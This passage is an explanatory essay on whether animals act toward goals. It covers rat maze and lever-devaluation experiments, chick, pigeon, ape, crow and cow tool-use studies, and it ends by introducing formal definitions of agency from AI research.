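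### Tolman and Honzik's three paths

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether rats choose a path by what lies further along it. They built a maze with three paths from the start to a food box. Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest. Paths 1 and 2 shared the last stretch to the food, while path 3 reached it separately.

Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, set out the procedure day by day:

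- **Day 1.** The rats ran each path once and then chose freely, and they came to prefer path 1.
- **Days 2 to 14.** On ten of the twelve daily runs, a block closed path 1 before it met path 2. The rats ran into the block, returned to the junction and usually took path 2, the shorter of the two remaining paths.
- **Day 15.** On seven test runs, the block stood on the stretch that paths 1 and 2 shared. After meeting it by way of path 1, the rats returned to the junction and preferred path 3.

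If the rats had relied on practice, they should have taken path 2 on day 15, because for thirteen days it had led to food when they found path 1 blocked. When they made their first test run, they had not yet found path 2 blocked as well. Tolman and Honzik credited them with the insight that one block closed both paths, and Tolman later used the term "cognitive map" for this kind of knowledge.

The rats already knew all three paths, so the experiment is closer to a consequence test than to a new-means test. The block changed what path 2 led to, and the rats tended to avoid that path without trying it first.

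In 1991 Ciancia re-examined the experiment and found serious problems with its methods and discrepancies in the reported number of trials. Later diagrams of the maze, including Tolman's own, were incomplete or wrong. However, Bouchekioua, Molet and Craddock (2010), in *Tolman et le Conditionnement Pavlovien*, point out that Dove and Thompson had already repeated the experiment in 1943, correcting the most serious flaws, and got the same result.

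Bouchekioua and colleagues accept the result but think that Pavlovian conditioning can explain it without a map, through a known effect called sensory preconditioning. If an animal learns that a light comes before a tone, and later that the tone comes before a shock, it will react fearfully to the light, although the light has never been followed by a shock. On their account, training in the maze teaches the rat that path 2 leads to the shared stretch, and running into the block teaches it that the shared stretch is closed. The rat links the two and avoids path 2.

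This explanation doesn't require the rat to have a map of the whole maze, but it does require the rat to learn what leads to what and to combine two separate experiences. A rat that chose this way would pass the consequence test. Some independent evidence also suggests that rats look ahead. At junctions where only one path leads to a hidden goal, they often pause and look back and forth, while cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, represent possible outcomes. This happens mostly when the problem is new and disappears with repetition.

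A network of connected places is enough to explain the 1930 result. Martinet and colleagues distinguish such a network from a set of separate routes and from a map that also includes distances and angles. Their simulated rats, which plan with a network, also choose path 3. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues tried a different maze that seemed to require a map with distances and angles. Rats learned to reach food by a winding path, and then the experimenters blocked it and opened 18 straight paths. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took the path that led almost directly to where the food had been.

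In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed 47 experiments with mazes of this type, including the original. Animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of them. The most common result, in 32 per cent, was a preference for paths right next to the blocked one. The original maze also had a lamp behind the food, which rats could have approached without working out a direction.

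These failures are good evidence against a general ability to work out shortcuts across unfamiliar ground. They don't refute the simpler claim that rats know how familiar paths connect, although Duvelle and Grieves note that critics have raised similar concerns about the 1930 experiment's methods.

### Practice and habit

After enough repetition, a detour can become a habit. Thorndike found that chickens tended to ignore a new shortcut after they had used a roundabout path 75 to 80 times. Dogs also tend to stick to a practised detour when a shorter way opens. Dogs that have used an opening in a fence become worse at going round the fence once the opening closes, but dingoes go round as efficiently as before.

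An animal's clear preference for one detour may not be a response to the barrier. In *Horizontal biases in rats' use of three-dimensional space*, rats climbing through a lattice met a barrier and went sideways before going up on 59 of 60 runs. But they had already preferred to go that way in training, before there was a barrier.

*Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance* describes 14 mice that needed a new route after a barrier closed their favourite one. They took 10.4 days on average to settle on a replacement. Only three settled on the second-shortest route, while the other 11 chose a route round the edge of the maze with fewer junctions. A mouse counted as settled when it took the same route in more than 75 per cent of trials on two consecutive days, so the 10.4 days measure how long a stable preference took to form, not how long the mice needed to find a way round. The study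 shows that practice can shape the detour an animal ends up with, and that the shortest route is not always the one it prefers.

An experimenter can distinguish habit from a choice based on the goal by controlling the animal's training and including problems in which the practised response is a poor one. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* describes a design that does both. Pigeons moved a Pac-Man figure around a touchscreen maze. They learned to steer it round barriers and to use portals in separate settings, then faced puzzles that combined the two for the first time. In one puzzle, the way to the portal led away from the target. In another, using a portal was inefficient, so a pigeon that used portals out of habit would do badly. A design like this gives better evidence that an animal has found a new means to its goal than Köhler could get from a dog whose experience with fences he didn't know.

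All these experiments change the way to the goal, but not what the goal is worth. Tolman changed its worth in an experiment published in 1932, which Bouchekioua and colleagues also discuss. He taught rats to go through a white curtain to reach a compartment with food. Then he put them directly into that compartment and gave them an electric shock. On his theory, they should have refused to run the maze again, but they went through the curtain to the compartment as before. After more training, he let them run the maze and shocked them when they arrived. They hesitated on the second run, and on the third none of them left the start. Knowing that the path led to a place where they had been shocked was not enough to make them avoid it until they were shocked at the end of their own run.

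## Rats pressing a lever for food they no longer want

Tolman's rats went back to a compartment where he had just shocked them, which suggested that rats might not act on an outcome's current value to them. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) studied a similar question with a much simpler task, in which a rat either presses a lever or doesn't.

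A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to press because it wants the food. Thorndike proposed instead that a reward merely strengthens the link between a situation and a response. On this view, past rewards have made the sight of the lever trigger a press, and the rat need not expect anything. Both explanations predict that the rat will press as long as the food is good and the lever works. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change either the food or what the lever does.

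### Making the food unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson changed the food, a procedure that psychologists call outcome devaluation:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received another type, which came whatever they did.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters paired one of the foods with illness. The experimental group came to dislike the food it had pressed for, and the control group came to dislike the other food.
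3. The rats could then press the lever again, but no food came.

The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the control group, both when the two foods came on separate days during training and when they alternated within a session. A general effect of illness can't explain the difference, because all the rats had learned to dislike one of the foods, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

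Leaving food out of the last step matters because if a rat pressed and got the unpleasant food, the taste could punish pressing and teach the rat to stop. Without food, pressing goes equally unrewarded in both groups, and the experimental group has an extra reason to stop only if its rats combine two things they learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

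*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports a related experiment with 16 thirsty rats. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever to get a drink, and the other half had to press the lever first. In a single session with sugar solution as the reward, the rats performed each action between 5.5 and 6.9 times a minute on average. Straight after the session, eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

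In the next day's test, without sugar, all the average rates were below 3.5 a minute. The rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first about as often. When sugar was available again, they soon cut down on both.

A follow-up experiment tested why the rats had kept performing the first action. All the rats had the injection straight after the session, and before the test half of them tasted the sugar again while the others tasted only water. The rats that had tasted the sugar performed the first action less. Apparently they had to discover that they now disliked the sugar before their dislike affected an action some way removed from it. Balleine and colleagues call this incentive learning. The psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats could press a lever less without incentive learning, but his rats didn't have to push open a panel to reach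 the food, so the press came closer to the reward.

### Giving the food away

The other procedure, contingency degradation, leaves the food as good as before but makes pressing pointless. The usual measure of contingency, as *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (2019) sets it out, is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

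ΔP is the probability of getting food with a press minus the probability of getting it without one. In the procedure in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016), rats had two levers, each for a different food. At first, each food had a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any second when the rat pressed its lever and no chance in a second when it didn't, so ΔP was 0.05. The experimenters then gave one of the foods a 5 per cent chance of arriving in seconds without a press too, which reduced its ΔP to zero.

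Rats in experiments like this typically press less on the lever whose food has become free, even though a press is as likely to bring food as it was before the change. If food simply strengthened whatever the rat had just done, there would be no obvious reason for this drop. Free food also fills the rat up and takes time to eat, which could reduce pressing of any kind, so the second lever serves as a comparison.

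Having two levers also helps with devaluation. In the same study, rats ate their fill of one food and then chose between the levers, neither of which delivered food during the test. Rats with and without earlier exposure to cocaine pressed less on the lever that had earned that food.

### A belief and a desire

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned these two procedures into criteria for explaining an animal's action by its mental states. The action must depend on a belief that it causes a certain result, which contingency degradation tests, and on a desire for that result, which devaluation tests. The belief and desire must also combine rationally, so that the animal acts because it believes the action will get it what it wants.

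In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson explain why they set such a demanding standard. People readily explain what animals do by beliefs and desires, and can even explain sunflowers turning to the light this way. Heyes and Dickinson argue that natural behaviour can't show whether such an explanation is right, because evolution will have made many automatic responses suit an animal's usual surroundings. An experimenter therefore has to put the animal somewhere its usual responses no longer make sense.

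Hershberger (1986) gave chicks this problem in *An approach through the looking-glass*. The experiment put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. Light sensors tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, so walking 10 centimetres towards the cup left it 10 centimetres further away, and walking 10 centimetres away from it brought it 10 centimetres closer. For the other 20, the cup moved only half as far as the chick did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

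Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and a minute to reach the cup in each. The chicks whose cup moved half as far succeeded on 94 per cent of trials when everything they could see moved with it, and on 99 per cent when the cup moved alone. The chicks whose cup moved twice as far succeeded on 22 and 35 per cent, respectively. Most of these chicks kept chasing the food away, some so fast that they slipped and fell. With the motor off, they reached the cup on nearly every trial.

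Approaching the cup in the usual way thus fails the consequence test, much as a thermostat does if an electrician connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The chicks could turn and walk the other way, so they didn't lack a suitable action. But they were very young and had spent their lives in small cages, so older birds might do better. Hershberger still thinks the chicks had a goal. On his view, a chick intends to see the cup grow larger, and its muscles carry this out automatically as long as walking has its normal effect on what the chick sees. The chick therefore chooses what to approach but not the movements that get it there.

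Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that persistence needn't be irrational. Sometimes reaching the food might be enough to maintain a chick's belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with an experiment in which a pigeon pecked at a visual signal for food. When pecking began to cancel the food, the signal lost its attraction and the bird stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. The pigeon resumed pecking because not pecking had brought food, which is hard to explain as a reasonable belief that pecking works. It is less clear that this applies to the chicks, since the food cup was the thing they wanted and not just a signal for it.

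Heyes and Dickinson admit that a failed test can also be misleading. When rats have learned to press for sugar solution while hungry, making them thirsty instead changes their pressing only if they have already had both the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for the sugar solution.

### When pressing becomes a habit

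After long training, rats often keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Psychologists call this behavior a habit. Dickinson argued in 1985 that the habit comes from a high, steady rate of pressing rather than from the number of presses. A rat that presses this way rarely experiences what happens when it presses less, so it loses the evidence that food depends on pressing. Dickinson concluded that the same activity can be a goal-directed action or a habit, depending on the training, so watching the movement will not always reveal which it is.

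Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), explain this with the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies how a system can learn from reward which actions to take. They propose that the brain has two ways of working out what an action is worth:

- Model-based control uses knowledge of what leads to what. The rat expects a press to deliver food and a visit to the food tray to let it eat the food, so it works out the value of pressing from what the food is worth now.
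- Model-free control uses a stored number for each action, which Daw and colleagues call a cached value. The number summarises how much reward has followed the action in the past, and contains no information about what the reward was.

A common rule for learning a stored value Q(s,a), for taking action a in situation s, is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)].

Here r is any immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and max Q(s′,a′) is the stored value of the best action in that situation. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each experience shifts the stored value. Suppose eating is worth 1 and, after long training, pressing also has a stored value of 1. Then, in another cage, the food makes the rat ill, so eating it is now worth 0. A model-based rat works out at once that pressing is worth 0 too. A model-free rat keeps pressing because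 nothing has changed its stored value of 1.

The two systems may give different estimates, and Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain uses the more certain one. Looking ahead makes good use of limited experience but becomes less reliable with each extra step. Stored values take much longer to become accurate but are easy to use. This would explain why rats press out of habit after long training, while their visits to the food tray, one step closer to eating, still depend on what the food is worth to them. Brain damage can also disrupt one kind of control while sparing the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation despite long training, whereas damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes rats insensitive to it even after only moderate training.

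*Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* (2019) objects that no coherent theory explains how the two systems work and interact, and that researchers use the terms confusingly. These objections are a reason for caution about the two-system explanation, but the behavioural differences don't depend on it.

The number of outcomes also seems to matter. Daw and colleagues report that rats trained for a long time on two actions, each earning a different food, remained sensitive to devaluation. They suggest that the rats' experience was spread over more actions, so each action's stored value took longer to become reliable. By contrast, the rats in *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) had two levers that earned the same food. They chose the correct lever for each of two signals, but pressed just as much after the food had been paired with illness.

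These experiments also differed in other ways, including their training, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But it suggests that a second outcome does more to keep behaviour goal-directed than a second lever. This partly supports the scope view, because greater breadth may help an animal keep choosing its actions by their outcomes. It doesn't show that breadth is required, though, since moderately trained rats pass the value test with one lever and one food.

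### Does long training reliably create habits?

The effect of long training has been hard to reproduce in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised pressing keys for snacks for three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people with one day's practice pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reported five failures to induce habits through extensive training, including attempts to replicate Tricomi's result. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) also found no effect of repetition on sensitivity to devaluation, although people did report that practised responses felt more automatic. It notes that researchers haven't always replicated the effect in animals either. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022),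 rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less on the lever associated with alcohol when given alcohol before a test, although individual rats varied.

In two later replication attempts, most people kept pressing after either amount of training. The researchers took this to mean that one day was enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who feels full may still press a key to earn food for later, or because there is nothing else to do.

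They therefore devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money. Of 107 people, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The extra training again made no difference, but this time most people stopped pressing for the devalued outcome. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about its new value. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier studies, they found that apparent habits were more common where devaluation had worked less well.

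This is good evidence that some people who seemed to be acting from habit were pursuing something they still wanted. It doesn't show that people have no habits. In other experiments, people gave their old, practised responses when they had to answer very quickly but responded correctly when they had more time.

### One ability or several?

An experimenter can run the value and consequence tests by recording only whether a rat presses the lever. The rat can do many other things in its cage, so its success doesn't prove that a creature with only two actions could pass. But neither test requires many possible actions, and neither does a similar causal definition of agents from computer science.

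If Daw and colleagues are right, model-based control should let an animal pass both tests, because the same calculation uses what an action leads to and what the result is worth. But the tests measure different things. An animal could notice that the food has become unpleasant without noticing that the food now comes even when it doesn't press the lever. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* recommends drawing conclusions only about what the experimenter changed.

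A rat that stops pressing the lever only has to withhold an action it already knows. Finding a new means requires more, because a rat could know what pressing leads to and how much the food is worth without knowing what else to try. To apply the new-means test, an experimenter would have to jam the lever and see whether the rat could get the food some other way.

One of Hershberger's chicks did find another way. It stood sideways in the runway and looked at a piece of glittery tape on the wall above the cup instead of at the cup. It then sidestepped until the tape was straight ahead, lowered its head and ate. It reached the food on 54 of its last 60 trials. The chick had many trials in which to stumble on this method, so it may not have worked it out in advance. Yet whenever it lowered its head too early or too late and saw the cup to one side, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did.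 Finding a new way to get the food therefore seems to be a separate ability from correcting the old one.

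## Animals that make and use tools

The chick that learned to sidestep towards its food cup found a new way to get to a place its legs could already take it. If a caged chimpanzee uses a stick to rake in a banana that lies well beyond her reach, she has also found a new means, but she has done something her body could not have done alone. The stick therefore increases the number of outcomes she can bring about.

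Tool use suggests that an animal can widen its range of actions because it already has a goal, whereas the ambitious scope view requires the wide range to come first. But this holds only if the animal picks up a stick because of what the stick can do. The behavior could look the same if the whole routine had evolved or a trainer had taught it piece by piece.

### Köhler's sticks and boxes

In the tool experiments Köhler describes in *The Mentality of Apes*, no detour led to the food, so the apes needed another object to get it. Tschego, an adult female, had lived for a year and a half in quarters with nothing to pick up except straw and a blanket. Köhler laid bananas outside her cage and sticks inside it. For more than half an hour she reached for the bananas, gave up and tried again, and took no notice of the sticks. Then some younger chimpanzees outside began to approach the bananas. Tschego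 leapt up, seized a stick, put its end behind the bananas and pulled them in.

Another female, Nueva, took about seven minutes to do the same. Two days later Köhler took her stick away, and she immediately tried rags, straw and her tin drinking bowl. A young male called Koko used a blanket, a stone, a piece of cardboard, the brim of an old straw hat and a stolen shoe. Köhler thought the stick had acquired a function for the apes, and that almost anything long and movable could take over that function. He didn't believe they mistook a shoe for a stick, since their eyesight was too good. The apes did well on the new-means test, whereas Fabre's wasp accepted only two substitutes for the antennae he had cut off her prey.

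The apes still had trouble with sticks they couldn't see in the same glance as the food. Tschego took a stick at once if it lay in the direction of the fruit, but when the sticks stood against the back wall, she looked straight at them and even stepped on them without using them. Köhler found that the problem faded with enough practice.

He also fixed food to the ceiling of a room that held six young chimpanzees and a wooden box. All six jumped for the food but couldn't reach it. After about five minutes one of them, Sultan, stopped in front of the box, tipped it towards the food, climbed on and jumped. Koko solved a similar problem in a quarter of an hour, but then failed to repeat the solution for 19 days and attacked the box in a rage more than once. An animal can evidently find a solution suddenly and still not understand it well.

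Sultan's best-known problem involved two bamboo rods. Each was too short to reach the fruit, but one fitted inside the other. Sultan pushed one rod along the ground with the other until it touched the fruit, but he couldn't pull the fruit in that way. Köhler put a finger into the opening of one rod as a hint, which didn't help. After more than an hour, Köhler stopped the experiment and left Sultan with the rods and a keeper. According to the keeper, Sultan was playing with the rods when he happened to hold them in a straight line. He pushed the thinner one into the thicker, jumped up, ran to the bars and began to draw in a banana.

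Sultan probably made this tool by luck, but he seems to have recognised straight away what it was good for. In later tests he joined three rods when the fruit was further away, and took them apart when the long pole got in his way. When Köhler plugged one opening with a block of wood, Sultan pulled the block out. When he found a rod with both ends closed, he looked at the ends and dropped it without trying to join it to the other.

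The apes used sticks to achieve several new kinds of outcome besides getting fruit. Grande, one of the young females, bit boards into splinters to poke people through the bars, and Sultan sharpened pieces of wood to poke about in keyholes. Chica, another female, used poles for vaulting.

### Pigeons with a box and a banana

Nobody knows how much of this was new to the apes. Sultan was already expert with sticks when Köhler started work, and Köhler knew nothing about Tschego's earlier life in Cameroon. The chimpanzees had come from the wild as juveniles, according to the University of Auckland's *Life stories of famous problem-solving chimps revealed* (2026), which describes the psychologist Javier Virués-Ortega's research into what became of them. They could have handled many sticks before anyone studied them.

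Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, tested how much past learning might explain. They chose pigeons because pigeons don't normally push objects towards targets or climb on them to reach things. An experimenter can therefore decide which of these skills a bird has. The full training had three parts:

1. The bird learned to push a small box towards a green spot, which the experimenters kept moving. They stopped rewarding pushes when there was no spot, and the bird never saw the banana during this training.
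2. It learned to climb onto a box, which the experimenters had fixed in place, and peck a toy banana hanging above it.
3. It spent time alone with the banana out of reach, until it stopped jumping and flying at it.

In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood somewhere else and there was no green spot. The first three birds stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, each began to push the box towards the banana, correcting its course on the way. When the box was underneath, the bird stopped, climbed up and pecked. Epstein and colleagues also tested birds with other training:

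| What the birds had learned | Number of birds | What they did in the test |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 4 | All solved it, though one took 24 minutes, mostly under bright filming lights |
| To push towards a target, climb and peck, but not to stop jumping | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana, then solved it after about 7 minutes |
| To climb and peck, and to push aimlessly | 2 | Pushed the box all over the floor; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
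| To climb and peck, but not to push | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| To peck, but not to climb | 2 | Stretched for the banana above the box, then gave up |

The pigeons met Köhler's standard of a sudden, smooth performance, but Epstein and colleagues explain their behaviour without appealing to insight. Jumping no longer brought food, so it soon died out and the birds turned to the box. Pushing the box under the banana recreated the scene in which a bird had learned to climb and peck, so it climbed and pecked. Epstein and colleagues admit that they couldn't fully explain why the birds pushed towards the banana. Birds that had learned to push but not to peck the banana didn't push the box to it until they had also been trained to peck it.

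This explanation can also cover longer sequences. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, Epstein (1987) put the box behind a door. The pigeon had separately learned to open doors, push boxes, climb and peck, and it quickly combined all four.

The pigeons had never pushed a box to a banana, so the sequence was new. Did they push the box in order to reach the banana? Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, first repeated the experiment with two birds. One failed at first, pushing the box around the arena for 20 minutes. Cook and Fowler then stopped rewarding it for pushing when no target was present, and briefly delayed its reward when a target was present. On its next test it succeeded in 128 seconds. The second bird, which had similar training, took 166 seconds.

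In a further experiment, Cook and Fowler taught pigeons to push two boxes, only one of which the birds could stand on, and rewarded them equally for pushing either. If the birds were choosing a means to the banana, they should have moved the box they could stand on. They moved both boxes extensively and showed no preference. Perhaps they couldn't tell which box would hold them, but then they weren't choosing a box for its usefulness either.

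Unlike the pigeons, Sultan dropped the closed rod without trying it. This is good evidence that he paid attention to whether an object would work. It doesn't show how he first came to join rods, because he had already done so many times.

### Betty's wire and the wild crows

Captive animals from tool-using species raise a further problem, because their wild relatives may already do what looks new in the laboratory. Wild New Caledonian crows use sticks to get insects and other food out of holes. In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002), Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik tested whether two captive crows would choose a hooked or a straight wire to lift a small bucket of food out of a pipe. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and the female, Betty, bent the straight one into a hook and lifted the bucket with it.

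The experimenters then offered the birds only straight wire. They excluded seven trials in which a bird dropped the wire into the pipe and couldn't retrieve it. In nine of the other ten, Betty bent the wire and got the food, and in the tenth the male got it with a straight wire. Betty usually wedged one end of the wire in sticky tape or held it with her feet, then pulled the other end sideways with her beak. In all but one case she tried the straight wire first. She had used hooks before but had never seen anyone make one, and her only known experience with bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier.

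Betty became a textbook example of animal invention, but young children struggle with a version of the same task. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* reports that children under five failed it and that most succeeded only at about eight. Four-year-olds have goals, so failing to invent a tool is weak evidence against having one.

*Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) gave reason to doubt that Betty had invented anything. In an experiment, 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems, and ten of the birds bent the shafts. They usually held the stem underfoot and pulled it with the bill, but one bird pushed its tools against hard surfaces and another wedged them into holes, much as Betty had wedged her wire. Rutz and colleagues later saw bending in the wild too. Betty had come from the wild as a young bird, so she may have been treating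 the wire as her species treats stems. Because garden wire bends more easily than a stem and keeps its shape, the same forceful pull would produce a sharp hook.

Rutz and colleagues object that the original experiment had no task for which a straight wire would do. If Betty had bent the wire there as well, that would have suggested a routine. They don't claim to have shown that she lacked understanding. *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006) describes a later experiment that comes closer to settling this. Betty had to straighten unfamiliar material in five trials, and she modified it appropriately in four of them. A habit of bending things wouldn't explain that, though five trials with one bird is limited evidence. Rutz and colleagues think that rooks now provide the most convincing case of hook-making from wire, because nobody has seen wild rooks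 use tools to get food. Someone would still have to check whether rooks bend things when they build nests.

### Joining short pieces into a long one

von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018), in *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, gave eight crows a problem similar to Sultan's and included the kind of control that Betty's experiment lacked. The crows first learned to push food along a track inside a box with a long wooden rod. The experimenters then replaced the rods with hollow and solid pieces, all too short to reach the food. A solid piece would stay in place if a bird pushed it firmly into a hollow one.

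Four of the eight crows joined pieces into a longer tool and got the food, after handling the pieces for four to six minutes. One joined them without any failed attempts, and the others failed three, seven and ten times first. The other four crows kept poking at the food with short pieces and rarely tried to combine them. The successful birds also joined drinking straws to rods when the experimenters changed the materials.

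The control used two tracks, one close enough to reach with a single piece and one too far away. Each bird had 12 trials with each track. The birds went straight to a joined tool on 79 per cent of trials when the food was far, compared with 29 per cent when it was near. If joining the pieces had become rewarding in itself, the distance of the food shouldn't have mattered so much. However, the difference was statistically reliable for only two of the four birds, and all four had practised with long and short rods at both distances before the test. They may have learned then that distant food requires a long rod, though they would still have had to make one in the test.

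Von Bayern and colleagues doubt that the first joined tools were accidents. Wild crows poke sticks into holes with rapid probing movements, whereas these birds pushed the pieces together slowly and hard, then took the joined tool to the box. This argument isn't decisive, because Sultan joined his first double rod in play and still took it straight to the bars.

The last test is harder to explain by luck. The experimenters gave three of the birds even shorter pieces, so a two-piece tool was too short. Two birds kept making two-piece tools. The third, Mango, tried to add another piece on the first trial, made a stable three-piece tool on the fourth, and later made four-piece tools. Being rewarded for joining two pieces would encourage a bird to join two again, as the other birds did. It less clearly explains why Mango treated a finished tool as part of a longer one. Von Bayern and colleagues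 say they don't know what process produced the solution.

### When is a means new?

Before calling a means new, an experimenter must know what the individual animal has done with similar objects, including in play, and which of its movements have earned it a reward. The pigeons show how much this history can explain. The experimenter must also know what the species does without training. Captive New Caledonian crows with no experience of tools spontaneously make and use some of the same tools as wild crows, according to *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*. An animal may also have had help. Köhler gave Sultan a hint with his finger, and Chica first stacked two boxes after watching Grande struggle with them. Only the first success can be new, because after that the animal has a reward to learn from.

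Some experimenters avoid these uncertainties by controlling the animals' whole history with the tool. *Stick dexterity in carrion crows* (Sugasawa, 2025) describes a study that trained three carrion crows, which don't naturally use tools, to rake food out of a slot with a stick. Over up to 2,000 trials, the tip of the stick took more efficient paths. This skill is known to have come from training, so it isn't a new means that the crows devised themselves.

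A complete history will always contain some relevant practice, because every tool-user reaches, grips and pulls with movements it has made before. If practice with the parts kept a means from counting as new, no animal or person would ever find a new one. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the combination is new. The pigeons' combination was new, but they had trouble with the second box. So the new-means test is most informative when the experimenter knows the animal's history and also offers it something familiar but useless for the problem.

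### A cow with a brush, and more rigid tool-users

Veronika, a 13-year-old pet cow in Austria, has to handle objects with her mouth. DW's *Meet Veronika, the clever cow with tools to scratch herself* (2026) reports on 70 trials in which the biologist Antonio Osuna-Mascaró gave her a deck brush. She lifted it with her tongue, gripped it in her teeth and scratched the rear half of her body. She used the bristled end two and a half times as often as the handle, in long, broad strokes on her back and other tough areas. She kept the handle for soft places such as her udder and navel, and moved it more gently there, though the researchers at first took her use of it for a mistake.

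The experimenters laid the brush down in random orientations, so Veronika couldn't have got this result by always picking it up the same way. Christian Nawroth, an expert on farm animals, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *It is demonstrated for the first time that a cow can use tools* that a study of one cow can show what a cow can do but not how many cows do it.

The cow had used other tools before the brush. Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence* describes how she began years earlier with fallen branches and later practised with sticks and rakes from her owner. She may have learned separately that bristles feel good on her back and that they feel bad on her udder. Even so, she chose between the brush's two ends according to what each would do, and she needed only her mouth to do it. An experimenter could run a consequence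 test by fitting the brush with soft bristles and a rough handle, then seeing whether she switched ends.

Köhler contrasted his apes' towers of boxes with a spider's web. The web is far better made, but he thought the spider has within it the main conditions for this particular work long before it has any occasion to build. A chimpanzee isn't born with a disposition to pile up boxes. If Köhler is right, the spider, like the household timer, does something elaborate without working out how. But he didn't test any spiders, and the digger wasp's elaborate routine turned out to be less rigid than it looked.

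Specialised and flexible tool use can also occur in the same species. Some New Caledonian crows cut tapered tools from the barbed leaves of pandanus trees. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* reports that captive adults that have never made these tools don't make them when given the leaves, even though they are already good with sticks. One of Köhler's apes, Rana, was not always flexible either. She liked to vault with poles, and she kept standing tiny sticks on end and lifting her foot as if to climb them. Once she held two short sticks end to end with her hand, so that they looked like a long one, and tried to use them for a jump.

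### Do tools show more than detours?

Detours and simple tool use both require an animal to stop reaching for food it can see and do something else first, using movements it already has. Much of what the apes did with sticks therefore looks like the ability Köhler's dog used to get round the fence, applied to more objects.

The dog is a reason for caution, because she could find a route to food but did not use a string to get it. She could run round a house to reach food that Köhler had thrown out of a window. But when he tied a string to some food and left the end under her nose, she ignored it, though she could easily have pulled it with her teeth or paws. Every chimpanzee he tested pulled the string. Either using an object requires an ability that finding a route does not, or this dog had learned a lot about routes but had never learned about strings.

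Making a tool does seem to require more than finding a way around a fence, because the dog looks for a path that already exists, whereas a three-piece rod has to be built. The best evidence here that an animal can do this without instruction comes from only one bird, Mango.

The link between flexibility and breadth is better supported. All eight of von Bayern's crows had beaks, short pieces and food they wanted, and all eight had used a long rod to get it. Once the long rods were gone, only four could still reach the food. The other four had the same pieces, but having them did not expand what these crows could bring about.

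## A mouse with two possible moves: three formal definitions

A mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese in one of the end squares, and it can move left or right. This mouse is simple enough that we can calculate everything about it, unlike a crow or a chimpanzee, and we can give it more moves without changing anything else. If having a goal required many possible actions, this mouse would be a poor candidate whatever it did.

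Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, treats defining goals precisely as a still unsolved problem. The definitions proposed so far depend on different facts about the mouse: whether a goal best describes its behaviour, whether it would act differently if its moves had other effects, and how much better than chance a goal predicts its moves.

### Is a goal the better description?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's idea that we can describe the same system mechanically or by what it wants. To describe it as a "device", we list its response to each input. To describe it as an "agent", we name its goal and assume that it usually picks the best action for reaching it. Each kind of description gives a probability to what the system actually did. If M_g is that probability for agents and M_d for devices, and we start out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

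P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

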